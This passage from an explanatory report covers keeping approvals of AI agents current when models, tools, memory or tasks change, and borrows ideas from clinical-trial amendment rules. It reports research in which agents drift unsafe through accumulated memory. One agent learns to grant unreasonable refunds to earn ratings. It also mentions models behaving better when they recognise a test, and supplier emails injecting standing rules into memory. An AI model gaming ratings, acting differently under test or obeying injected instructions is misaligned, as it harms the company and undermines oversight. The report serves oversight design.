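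The single-file rule missed 55% of relevant commits, but Hossen chose operations in which the approved file relies on others, so this share is not an estimate for software in general. Depending on the kind of operation, it ranged from 1 of 24 relevant commits to 145 of 184. Resampling the 20 repositories gave a 95% interval of 36% to 71%. These were ordinary edits with no attacker involved. In one demonstration, Hossen changed a single line in a separate configuration file and reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved file did not change, so a check on that file passed.

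The intermediate rule depends on someone listing the right files. Hossen asked two coding agents to list them, and in 59 of 62 runs they included every file on the hand-traced list. In two of the other three runs, they left out all the files that defined what the deployment would create, and nothing in the record showed the omission. Hossen concludes that the checking software should take the list from a source it can verify and treat the agent's version as a proposal.

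People found the work hard too. Of 30 draft lists, the audit left only 8 unchanged, and Hossen excluded 7 cases because nobody could complete the list. Files refer to each other by name, but someone who approves an AI agent has no such references to follow when listing, for example, the kinds of invoice the model handles reliably. A grant's list of assumptions will therefore be incomplete, which is a good reason to give the grant an expiry date as well.

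### Evidence that is sound but no longer applies

Shajari's distinction between valid and applicable evidence helps with writing down the assumptions. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions under which it was gathered still hold. Suppose an agent learns from experience and revises its own memory and skills, taking its harness from version 17 to version 18. A test report on version 17 may still be valid, but it does not apply to version 18 if its results depended on what changed.

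To check whether evidence still applies, the company has to store each piece with the conditions it depends on. Shajari's sample record for a trading agent lists three: the market is in a normal or elevated state, the model is version M1, and the market data is no more than 30 seconds old. If one of these conditions fails, the software finds the claims that relied on the evidence, and the company's policy determines how much authority the agent loses. For example, an agent might lose permission to trade but keep permission to analyse the market.

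The conditions can also be deliberately broad. If a test covered several versions of a harness and the results justify a conclusion about small updates, the record can include small updates in the conditions, and the evidence will still apply after the next one.

Shajari tried the scheme in a simulated trading system. When the market moved into a state that the evidence did not cover, the software cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew its permission to trade live. The software restored both when the market returned to a state that the evidence covered. The agent itself did not change at any point. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on the permissions. In another test, Shajari applied two policies to identical evidence after the same change. The cautious policy allowed orders of up to $1,000 and no live trading, while the other allowed live orders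 of up to $5,000. The agent's authority therefore depended on how much risk the firm would accept as well as on the evidence.

These tests show that software can apply such rules and use a version counter to reject orders approved under an earlier limit. They show little about whether the rules would make a real agent safer. Shajari designed the framework, the software and the scenarios, and has patent applications pending in the area. The tests fed each change directly to the software, so they did not measure whether a monitor would have noticed it. They used one kind of business and a simulated broker, with no comparison against a well-built existing system. In the most relevant test, a new model replaced the old one, and Shajari reports that the agent's authority fell but not by how much.

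Shajari also acknowledges that valid and applicable evidence can still make an agent look better than it is in real use if the model recognised that it was being tested. Better record-keeping will not remove that doubt.

### The invoice agent's grant

If the company had written down its approval of 1 March in this way, the grant might have looked like this.

| Entry | Terms |
|---|---|
| System approved | The pinned model release used in the test, with version 1 of the harness: its instructions, mailbox connection, matching script and payment tool |
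| Task and phase | Match supplier invoices to orders and schedule payments; no negotiating, and no adding suppliers |
| Effect ceiling | Read the supplier mailbox, run the matching script, and schedule dollar payments of up to $2,000 each and $400,000 a week in total, only to suppliers on file |
| Active authority | Starts at the ceiling; falls to $500 a payment if a clerk's weekly check of 50 payments finds an error; returns to $2,000 when the clerk signs off a later check with no errors |
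| Evidence | No wrong payments in a test on 300 invoices; applies only to the approved system and the kinds of invoice tested |
| Assumptions | Invoices are in dollars; staff maintain the supplier list; the agent's account cannot edit bank details; the payments system enforces the limits |
| Owner | The finance manager, who alone may issue a new grant; a named engineer must report changes to the manager |
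| Expiry | 31 August, or the day the supplier retires the model release, if that is sooner |
| Changes it may survive | Spelling corrections to the instructions; suppliers added or removed by staff |
| After any other change to the system or task | The agent schedules no payments until the manager has reviewed the change |

The finance team can now answer the questions that the signature left open. Switching to a newer model suspends the grant, because the envelope does not include that model. Neither the ceiling nor the evidence covers an invoice in euros. Negotiating discounts is outside the task, even if the agent could do it well.

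The company solved the bank-details problem by removing that power from the agent's account. Removing a permission the task doesn't need takes less work than checking whether it is still harmless each time a new model arrives.

The weekly check is a modest safeguard. If 2 of the week's 200 payments are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 44% chance of including at least one. The clerk would probably find a persistent problem within a few weeks, but could easily miss it in the first week.

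The payments system can enforce the limits on amounts and suppliers by itself, but it can't enforce the entry for the model. The company needs a check that compares the running system with the first row of the table before each payment. It also needs a person who will recognise a change in the job that no software has recorded.

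## Noticing that the model, its tools or its task has changed

The conditions in a grant protect the company only if someone finds out when one of them fails. Selecting a newer model leaves a record in a settings file. Other changes come from the supplier without any action by the company, or build up slowly in the agent's memory. Some leave no trace in software because only the agent's job has changed.

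### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make a grant out of date into six classes, which serve as a checklist. A change in one of these classes doesn't necessarily end the grant, because the transition envelope may allow it. The table applies the classes to the invoice agent.

| Class | Example | How the company could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | Someone selects a newer model or edits the instructions | Compare the model's name and a fingerprint of the instructions with the grant before each payment |
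| Capability | An update lets the payment tool issue refunds | Compare tool versions, and test what each tool actually does |
| Delegation | The agent starts passing difficult invoices to a sub-agent on a cheaper model | Log every sub-agent with its model and permissions |
| Task or phase | The agent stops drafting payments for a clerk and schedules them itself | Require a separate credential for each phase |
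| Trust context | A sentence from a supplier's email becomes a standing rule in the agent's memory | Record where each memory entry came from |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the rule that limits payments to suppliers on file | Regularly attempt a payment that the system should refuse |

The classes overlap. Suppose a supplier writes that its invoices never need a matching order. If the agent reads this while handling one invoice, the damage is limited to that invoice. If it saves the sentence as a rule, the supplier has written part of the agent's instructions, so both the trust context and the control state have changed. Zhang and Zhang therefore look at whether new content can influence later actions under the grant, rather than counting every changed byte.

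Comparing tool versions can also raise false alarms, since a tool with a new version number may do exactly what the old one did.

A change in how an agent's permissions are enforced can look like a routine setting. In October 2026 OpenAI added an option to its Agents API, a service for running agents, that lets a model approve or deny some of an agent's permission requests, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. If a developer turned this on for an agent whose requests used to go to a person, the agent's own model and tools would stay the same, but the manager who approved the agent may have been relying on that person's review.

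### When only the task moves on

A change of task or phase is the easiest kind for software to miss. A coding agent can move from testing a program to publishing it without any change in the agent itself. Zhang and Zhang prove that such a step can still change the authority the agent needs.

One definition of an agent's need is the collection of all sets of effects that would be enough to finish its current step. During testing, the single effect of running tests on the local machine may be enough. Publishing requires changing a copy of the code that other people use, so no set without that effect is enough. A program that compared fingerprints of the agent before and after it moved from testing to publishing would find no difference, even though the agent's need had changed.

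An agent that drafts emails and then starts sending them is in the same position. The move from drafting to acting can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose the invoice agent only drafts payments, and in March a clerk reads every draft. By May the clerk approves the whole day's list with one click, so the agent's mistakes now reach the bank even though it still only drafts payments.

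Zhang and Zhang recommend tying authority to a phase, drawing the phases from a fixed list, and putting an explicit gate between them. One way to build the gate is to give each phase its own credential. The agent then can't begin sending until somebody issues the sending credential, and software can record that event. This doesn't work where one permission covers both drafting and sending, and it would not detect the clerk's new habit. To detect that, the company could track how often the clerk corrects a draft and how long the list stays open before approval.

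A change can also happen between an approval and the action it allowed. Shajari describes a trade that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. A program that treats the trade as already approved will carry it out under the old limit. The invoice agent schedules payments in advance, so the company should run its check again just before each payment goes out.

### How a different model arrives under the same name

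How far pinning protects a company depends on the supplier. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. But the names can be misleading, because `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed release, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-5` was a pointer to the latest dated release of that version.

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic can change the software that routes requests, the classifiers that screen for safety, and the method that turns the model's calculations into text. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences, and are the most likely explanation when a model starts to behave differently under the same ID.

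OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault in how both models processed images, without changing the models' names. It recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. An agent that used either model to read scanned invoices would probably have improved, but its test results from 23 September would have been out of date.

Default settings can change as well. On 30 October, OpenAI's Agents API began condensing long conversations in the background unless the developer chose otherwise. Some model names are also meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest` four times between 24 June and 24 November, and recommends other models for production use.

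Google went further and redirected names that it had presented as stable. In its documentation, Google advises most production applications to use a specific stable model, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, and says that such models "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, it announced that it was automatically routing requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. It also routed requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which it had released only eight weeks earlier, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. A company that had followed Google's advice and had not changed its settings was now running a different model.

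A supplier's assurance that a model will stay available may also not hold for long. On 18 September Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. By 2 November it had deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 1 December it routed requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of suppliers' announcements. The replacement comes from a different product line and has different rules for tool calls.

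Suppliers also differ in how much warning they give before retiring a model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. For previews, it may give only about two weeks. Google's minimum for previews is two weeks, but on 26 February 2026 it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, 11 days later. It then pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, one user objected to the short notice and another found the new model much worse at writing.

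When Anthropic or OpenAI retires a model, requests to it fail. The outage alerts the company using the model to the change, whereas redirecting requests to another model allows invoices to be processed as usual and hides the change. Failure is therefore the safer default when a permission depends on a particular model. A company whose supplier redirects requests should check which model the supplier reports having used, if it reports one, as well as the model named in the company's own settings.

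Notices also have to reach the right person. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own service, but tells customers on cloud platforms to check the shutdown dates themselves, because some platforms set their own. OpenAI publishes its shutdown dates in a form that software can read. A supplier's email may go to whoever opened the account, so the invoice company could have a program check the date every day and alert both the engineer and the finance manager.

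### Change through memory and learned skills

An agent that keeps notes on its work changes a little with every task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety. They had a coding agent work through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and store the strategies it drew from the work, while the model's weights stayed the same. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests on which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

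Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

The decline can also be sudden. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had then started to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The invoice agent could learn something similar if suppliers thanked it for paying quickly.

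Learned skills cause trouble when an agent reuses them somewhere new. One agent in the study wrote a tool for removing names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes a related failure in which an agent may keep using a procedure that once worked after its surroundings or goals have changed, because nothing retests the procedure before each use.

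Shao and colleagues used models from 2025, but later work found the same pattern. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured how often attacks on agents succeeded after every 20 steps of learning. Attacks succeeded more often early on, even though all the stored experience came from harmless tasks, and the success rate didn't return to its starting level for any model. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. These experiments used harmful requests and simulated settings, so they don't measure how often an agent that pays invoices would make errors. They do show that when an agent has a memory, an unchanged model is weak evidence that its behaviour is unchanged.

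Ordinary monitoring may miss such changes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights can become less reliable across sessions while still giving well-formed replies. If errors do increase, the cause might be the agent's accumulated memory or harder tasks. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) separates these causes by varying how much history the agent has accumulated while controlling for changes in the incoming tasks.

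A company can check whether changes in an agent's memory have affected its work by keeping dated copies of that memory. For example, it can run the same invoices through the agent twice, once with the memory from 1 March and once with today's. If the agent does worse only with today's memory, the invoices did not cause the difference.

### What a retest can show

After noticing a change, the natural response is to run the old test again. Its value depends heavily on the number of runs.

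The calculation for the 300 invoices in March works for any number of independent runs, n, without a mistake. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is the value at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and halving it takes 600 clean runs in total. A few failures raise the bound, as the table shows.

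| Failures | Upper bound, 300 runs | Upper bound, 600 runs | Upper bound, 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

By the same arithmetic, an agent that passes ten out of ten test queries could still have a failure rate of about 26% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs).

Finding out whether a new version is worse than the old one takes more runs, because chance affects both results. Suppose the old version fails 1% of the time and the company wants to detect a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of raising a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.645 and 0.842. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

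n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.03 − 0.01)²

n ≈ 6.18 × 0.039 / 0.0004 ≈ 603

The company needs about 600 runs of each version. With 300 of each, it would detect the rise only a little more than half the time. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 1,800 runs of each.

All these figures apply only if the runs are independent. If the company makes 600 runs by processing 60 invoices ten times each, an invoice that the agent gets wrong once will probably go wrong again. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same invoice, the 600 runs provide about as much information as 109 independent ones, and even if every run succeeds, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3%.

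### Abilities the old test cannot reveal

Repeating a test won't reveal abilities that the test doesn't require. Processing the 300 invoices never required an agent to get through the confirmation screens for suppliers' bank details. To find out whether the new model can, someone has to give it that task in a copy of the payments system and make a serious attempt to get it to succeed. A model that fails after one careless attempt might still succeed with better instructions or more time.

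AI developers' safety frameworks set out when to test a model again for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers new frontier models and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Developers revise these rules, so the current versions may set different thresholds.

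A company with a pinned model can learn the most from the trigger based on accumulated improvements. People find better ways to use a model after its release, so an agent may become able to do something new when an engineer improves only its harness. The company still needs its own assessments, because the developers' assessments concentrate on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and would not show a finance manager whether the new model can change a supplier's bank details.

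### The invoice agent's replacement

Suppose the supplier announces on 1 June that it will retire the invoice agent's model on 31 July, giving the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises. An engineer runs the recommended replacement on 600 invoices, and it makes two wrong payments.

The observed error rate is 0.33%, or about two wrong payments every three weeks at the current volume. The 95% upper bound is about 1%, almost the same as for the old model after its 300 clean runs. The test practically rules out a true rate of 3%, because an agent with that rate would make two or fewer mistakes in 600 runs only about twice in a million such tests. If the manager was content in March with evidence that the error rate was probably below 1%, the replacement has met that standard for the kinds of invoice tested.

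The result doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse than the old one. The old model made no mistakes and the new one made two, but the new one had twice as many runs. If both had the same error rate and made two mistakes between them, the new model would make both about 44% of the time.

The engineer should also look at the two incorrect payments. Paying a $40 invoice twice is a nuisance. But if both errors sent money to the wrong supplier because two firms have similar names, the agent may repeat the mistake every time those firms send an invoice, and this would not be visible in the average error rate. If the engineer then rewrites the instructions to prevent it, the corrected agent needs its own test, because the 600 runs were of the earlier version.

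The test also did not cover emails with hidden instructions, invoices in euros, or attempts to reach the bank-details screen. The company removed the agent account's access to that screen in March, so it should confirm that the payments system still blocks such attempts.

The best comparison would run both models on the same 600 invoices and focus on those that only one model gets wrong. Even this might not settle which model is better. If the old model alone failed on five invoices and the new model alone on one, two equally good models would still produce a split at least that favourable to the new model about 11% of the time. But the comparison would show which kinds of invoice each model gets wrong. The company has to run it before 31 July, while the old model is still available.

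## Sorting changes by how much review they need

The engineer has tested the invoice agent's replacement model, and somebody now has to decide whether the company can switch to it. Under the grant of 1 March, almost every change goes to the finance manager, and the agent stops paying suppliers until the manager has reviewed it. This is safe but disruptive, because rewording a sentence in the instructions stops payments just as a new model does. A manager who has to approve dozens of trivial edits will also have less time to review important changes. Ethics boards deal with this problem by sorting changes before reviewing them.

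### How ethics boards sort amendments

Under the Common Rule, investigators can't change an approved study until the review board agrees. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) allows an exception only for changes needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. For example, if a batch of a study drug is contaminated, the investigator can stop giving it immediately.

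The exception lets the investigator act first, but the board still reviews the change afterwards. The University of Wisconsin–Madison expects such changes to be rare and requires a report within 14 business days, or five for studies of investigational devices. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025) then requires the board to determine whether the changed study is consistent with participants' continued welfare.

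The regulation lets a single reviewer approve minor changes but doesn't define "minor", and US agencies have given different guidance on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held that a change that increases risk to participants is not minor. HHS's research protection office asked whether the change would materially affect the assessment of risks and benefits. A slight increase in risk could therefore be minor for HHS but not for the FDA. In 2011, a committee that advises HHS compared the two approaches and proposed a single test, under which a change is minor if it does not materially increase risk, reduce benefit or reduce scientific merit.

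The committee's examples are more useful than its definition. Enrolling 105 people instead of 100 or replacing the principal investigator with someone equally qualified would be a minor change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the protocol would need no review, but even an administrative change to a consent form would need at least a quick review. Without agreed federal guidance, institutions have set their own rules. Resnik and co-authors found that most of the top US research institutions define a minor change, but that the definitions vary considerably.

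In the UK, a drug trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, sorts changes to the trial by how much review they need. The UK has called these changes "modifications" since 28 April 2026, but the idea is the same. According to the Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs England's research ethics committees, a modification is substantial if it is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability or robustness of the data. The HRA uses the same test for other kinds of research.

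A substantial modification to a clinical trial needs approval in advance, unless it is an urgent safety measure. For a change to an "important detail", such as the trial's title, the sponsor only has to notify the authorities. The sponsor can make minor changes, such as using different technical equipment, without notifying the authorities, but must keep a record of them.

The HRA's list of substantial modifications includes withdrawing a trial's independent data monitoring committee, which watches the results for signs of harm. This removes the people most likely to notice that the treatment is hurting participants, even though it does nothing to participants directly. The list also includes a change of chief investigator, which the US committee would treat as minor if the successor were equally qualified. A board can judge a successor's qualifications from training and past studies, but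 a company that replaces an agent's model has no comparable record of how the new model behaves in the company's harness, so it has to run tests.

### How often approved plans change, and why

Amendments are a large part of an ethics board's work. In the year to March 2022, ethics committees in England reviewed 2,674 new studies at full meetings and 7,175 substantial amendments, according to the Health Research Authority. Another 751 new studies went through a lighter process, so the committees handled about two substantial amendments for every new study. The median time to an opinion was 19 days for an amendment and 31 days for a new study reviewed at a full meeting.

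This load depends heavily on which changes the authorities class as substantial. The Health Research Authority's *Amendments* reports that non-substantial amendments rose from 9,803 in 2018 to 13,984 in 2024, while substantial ones fell slightly. The agency attributes the rise to a category it introduced in 2020, when it stopped treating some changes to drug trials, such as adding a National Health Service hospital, as substantial.

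Most clinical trials change at some point. Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cite studies in which between 34% and 59% of trials modified their protocol after approval. Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, found that 90 of 100 trials paid for by the UK's main public funder of health research reported changes to their methods. The trials reported 846 changes in total, including 42 in one trial. About 41% of the changes were clarifications, which may partly explain why so many trials reported changes. But 90 is probably an undercount, because several trials that reported no changes had published more than one version of their protocol.

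Mott and colleagues found that 45% of the changes they could date came within a year of ethical approval, when hospitals start recruiting patients and discover which instructions are unclear or unworkable. Only 204 of the changes had a stated reason. The most common reasons were recommendations from oversight committees, COVID-19, new clinical guidance and feedback from participating hospitals.

The study did not assess how many of these changes were avoidable. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite reviews estimating that between a third and a half of amendments to trials run by drug companies were avoidable.

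Joshi (2023), in *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted*, examined 242 amendments to studies sponsored by one group of NHS hospitals and interviewed 11 of its research staff to find the underlying causes. The most common reason given on the amendment forms was to reach the recruitment target. In the interviews, however, staff described researchers who rushed the first application knowing that they would amend it later, and who did not consult the people who would have to run the study. One interviewee had applied for ethical approval before the trial's oversight committee had reviewed the plan, intending to submit the committee's recommendations as an amendment.

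Eleven volunteers from one organisation cannot show how common this is. But companies face the same temptation, because they can approve an agent quickly and plan to fix it later. The finance team could avoid some changes to the invoice agent by asking the clerks who handle unusual invoices for comments before the manager signs.

Joshi also notes that some experienced researchers may make a protocol less precise to avoid having to amend it. A grant worded only as "handles supplier payments" would stay valid after nearly any change to the invoice agent, but only because it specifies so little about what the manager approved.

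### Agreeing to a change before anyone makes it

A change needs less review if the approver has already considered it. The UK's drug regulator, the MHRA, automatically approves certain substantial modifications to clinical trials, as it explains in *Clinical trials for medicines*. *Route B substantial modifications* (2025) lists them, including some changes that regulators in the EU or the United States have already approved. The sponsor must make reasonable enquiries and know of no significant new safety concern about the drug. The MHRA can still choose to carry out a full review, and if a change needs an ethics committee's opinion, the committee reviews it as usual.

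The FDA goes further for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that its makers expect to retrain regularly. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. A manufacturer that follows the plan can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

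In guidance for AI devices that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** Each planned change has to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test it.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and what result counts as a pass.
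- **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers what the changes might do in combination.

A plan for software that looks for bleeding on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from another make of scanner, provided the new version misses no more bleeds than the approved one on a fixed set of scans. If the new version fails this test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to add tumour diagnosis, because planned changes should keep the device within its intended use.

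The EU's AI Act also treats planned changes differently. The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must first put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43.

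Responsibility can also move to the customer. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a business takes on a provider's obligations when it substantially modifies or repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use.

Most of these rules do not apply yet because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Paying suppliers' invoices is not one of the listed uses, so the invoice company can borrow from the Act without being bound by this part of it.

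The FDA's plans are the better template for agents because they attach a test to each planned change. A transition envelope that listed only "future model releases" would allow even a very bad model. The invoice company could instead write that the grant stays valid when it moves to the supplier's next pinned release if the new model makes at most two wrong payments on 600 test invoices and cannot reach the bank-details screen in a serious attempt.

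The pass mark is a compromise between passing weak models and failing good ones. A model with a true error rate of 1% would meet the invoice part of the test about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.25% about 81% of the time. The better model would still fail roughly one time in five, but failing only means that the finance manager has to look at it more closely. The plan must also limit retries. If the engineer could run three sets of 600 invoices and report only the best, the 1% model's chance of passing would rise from 6% to 17%.

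### Three outcomes for a change to an agent

The UK test for drug trials covers participants' safety and the reliability of the data, and the HRA's examples show that losing independent monitoring matters too. The equivalent questions for an AI agent are whether a change could alter what the agent can do to the outside world, stop the test results from applying, or make people or software less able to notice a mistake and stop it.

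The answers lead to one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | Who decides | When the change can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | The change could not alter effects, evidence or oversight | Nobody; the engineer logs it | At once |
| Quick review | It could affect part of the evidence, and a test can show whether the agent still meets the owner's standard; or the grant lists the change with its own test | One reviewer who did not propose it | When the reviewer approves |
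| Full re-approval | It could take the agent's effects beyond the ceiling, weaken oversight, or leave most of the evidence inapplicable | The grant's owner | When the owner issues a new grant |

Changes that affect the evidence need less review than changes to effects or oversight because a test can often settle whether the agent is still acceptable. If the owner has decided that an error rate below 1% is acceptable, a competent reviewer can check whether a changed agent still meets that standard. The owner has to decide whether the company should risk $5,000 on a single payment or manage with fewer checks, because no test can show how much risk to accept. If a change makes most of the evidence inapplicable, the owner is effectively deciding about a new agent.

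The rule uses "could" because nobody knows for certain what a change will do before making it. A reviewer who can't tell whether a change weakens oversight should send it to the owner. Under the Common Rule, a single reviewer can approve a minor change but cannot refuse it. A company can use a similar arrangement, in which the quick reviewer either approves the change or passes it to the owner, and the change waits for a decision.

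Cuts to an agent's powers should take effect immediately but get a quick review afterwards, because they can cause harm. The HRA's list of substantial modifications includes a significant decrease in participants' radiation exposure as well as an increase. If the company removed the invoice agent's access to past orders, the agent would probably match invoices badly.

Agents also need a hazard exception. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the invoice agent or lower its limits without approval if waiting would let harm continue. Wisconsin's reporting deadline is 14 business days, but the agent makes about 560 payments in that time, so a same-day report would be more suitable.

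The exception should not cover new powers, even in an emergency. If the agent has sent money to a fraudster, for example, a clerk can ask the bank to recover it, so the agent does not need a refund tool to get it back quickly. An emergency change of model is harder to classify because it removes a hazard but introduces an untested agent. The company can allow the change temporarily, with a lower payment limit, until the owner completes a full review.

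### Six changes to the invoice agent

The table applies the rule to six changes that the company might plausibly make.

| Change | Effects | Evidence | Oversight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | Within the ceiling | May no longer apply in part | Usually unchanged | Quick review |
| New model | Within the ceiling | Mostly inapplicable | Unchanged | Full re-approval, or quick review if the grant planned for it |
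| $5,000 payment limit | Beyond the ceiling | None for larger payments | Unchanged | Full re-approval |
| Second mailbox | Beyond the ceiling | None for its senders and invoices | Unchanged | Full re-approval |
| Sub-agent for difficult invoices | Within the ceiling if it can't pay | Weak for difficult invoices | Unchanged if the company logs its work | Quick review |
| Logging switched off | Within the ceiling | Unchanged for now | Weaker | Full re-approval |

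**Reworded instructions.** Suppose the engineer shortens the paragraph about part deliveries. The payments system still enforces the limits, so a reviewer only needs to see a new run of the invoice test that includes enough part deliveries. But if the agent previously had to ask a clerk whenever an order number was missing, and the engineer rewrites the instructions to let it use its judgement, fewer invoices will reach a person. This weakens oversight, so the change should go to the finance manager.

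The grant of 1 March lets spelling corrections through without review. This is reasonable but not completely safe, because a model acts on the wording of its instructions and a spelling correction can reverse an instruction, as when "do now pay" becomes "do not pay". The US committee was stricter about consent forms than about protocols, and participants similarly rely on the wording of a consent form when they decide whether to take part.

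The replacement model needs full re-approval because the March grant did not cover a change of model, even though the replacement made only two wrong payments in a test of 600. The finance manager also has to consider what the test left out, such as emails with hidden instructions. If the manager writes a test for the next model into the new grant, a quick review could be enough for that change.

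If the payment limit rises to $5,000 and the grant's weekly cap stays at $400,000, the most the company can lose in a week is the same as before. However, 80 bad payments would be enough to reach the cap instead of 200, so staff would have less time to notice. The new limit also lets in larger invoices, which the company has not tested.

Letting the agent read a second mailbox would exceed its ceiling, which covers one named mailbox, even though reading more email may seem harmless. If the second belongs to the finance director, the agent could copy confidential information from it into a payment reference, and more outsiders could send the agent misleading instructions.

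The company could make this kind of change easier by approving criteria for choosing mailboxes in advance. The HRA treats many new trial sites as a mere detail because sponsors are expected to explain how they will select sites in their first application. Similarly, the next ceiling could cover any mailbox that receives only supplier invoices and passes the company's security checks. Adding such a mailbox would then need only a quick review of how the agent handles a sample of that mailbox's invoices.

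Suppose the agent passes difficult invoices to a sub-agent that runs on a cheaper model and can suggest matches but not make payments. Rerunning the March test would reveal little about the sub-agent if only 15 of the 300 invoices were difficult. Even if it got all 15 right, its true error rate could be as high as 18%. The reviewer should ask for a test made up of difficult invoices, or have a clerk check every suggestion until the company has enough results. If the sub-agent could make payments itself, the finance manager would have to approve its use.

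An engineer might switch off the agent's logging to save on storage. The agent would pay the same invoices, so no test of its work would show a difference. But staff could no longer trace how a wrong payment happened or see what the sub-agent had done. The University of Kentucky likewise counts monitoring among the things a revision must leave substantially unchanged if one reviewer is to approve it. The "record only" outcome also depends on having a record, so the agent should stop paying suppliers if its logging fails.

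### When small changes add up

Each change can pass review even if nobody would have approved all of them together. The US committee would let one reviewer approve enrolling 105 people instead of 100. An investigator who added five people ten times would enlarge the study by half.

For agents, the danger is greater if the reviewer compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose the invoice agent starts with an error rate of 0.5%, and each of ten rewordings adds 0.2 percentage points. It ends at 2.5%, which means five wrong payments a week instead of one. With the same allowance for false alarms and missed problems as in the earlier comparison of two versions, the number of test invoices needed for each version is:

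- to detect one step, from 0.5% to 0.7%: about 18,000
- to detect the total rise, from 0.5% to 2.5%: about 450

Changes that the company could never afford to detect one at a time are easy to detect once they add up. The reviewer should therefore compare each new version with the one the owner approved, and the company should keep a copy of the approved version for as long as its model is available.

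Changes can also interact, as when a newly installed package and a later configuration edit together open a connection to the internet. Nobody is likely to examine all 45 pairs that ten changes form, but five changes form only 10 pairs.

One remedy is a cumulative limit. For example, the finance manager could reassess the whole agent after five quick reviews or 30 recorded changes, whichever comes first. These numbers are a matter of judgement, and the company should lower them if the reassessments keep finding problems. Ethics boards have a similar safeguard. Under HHS guidance from 2010, reviewing amendments one at a time does not generally count as continuing review of the whole study.

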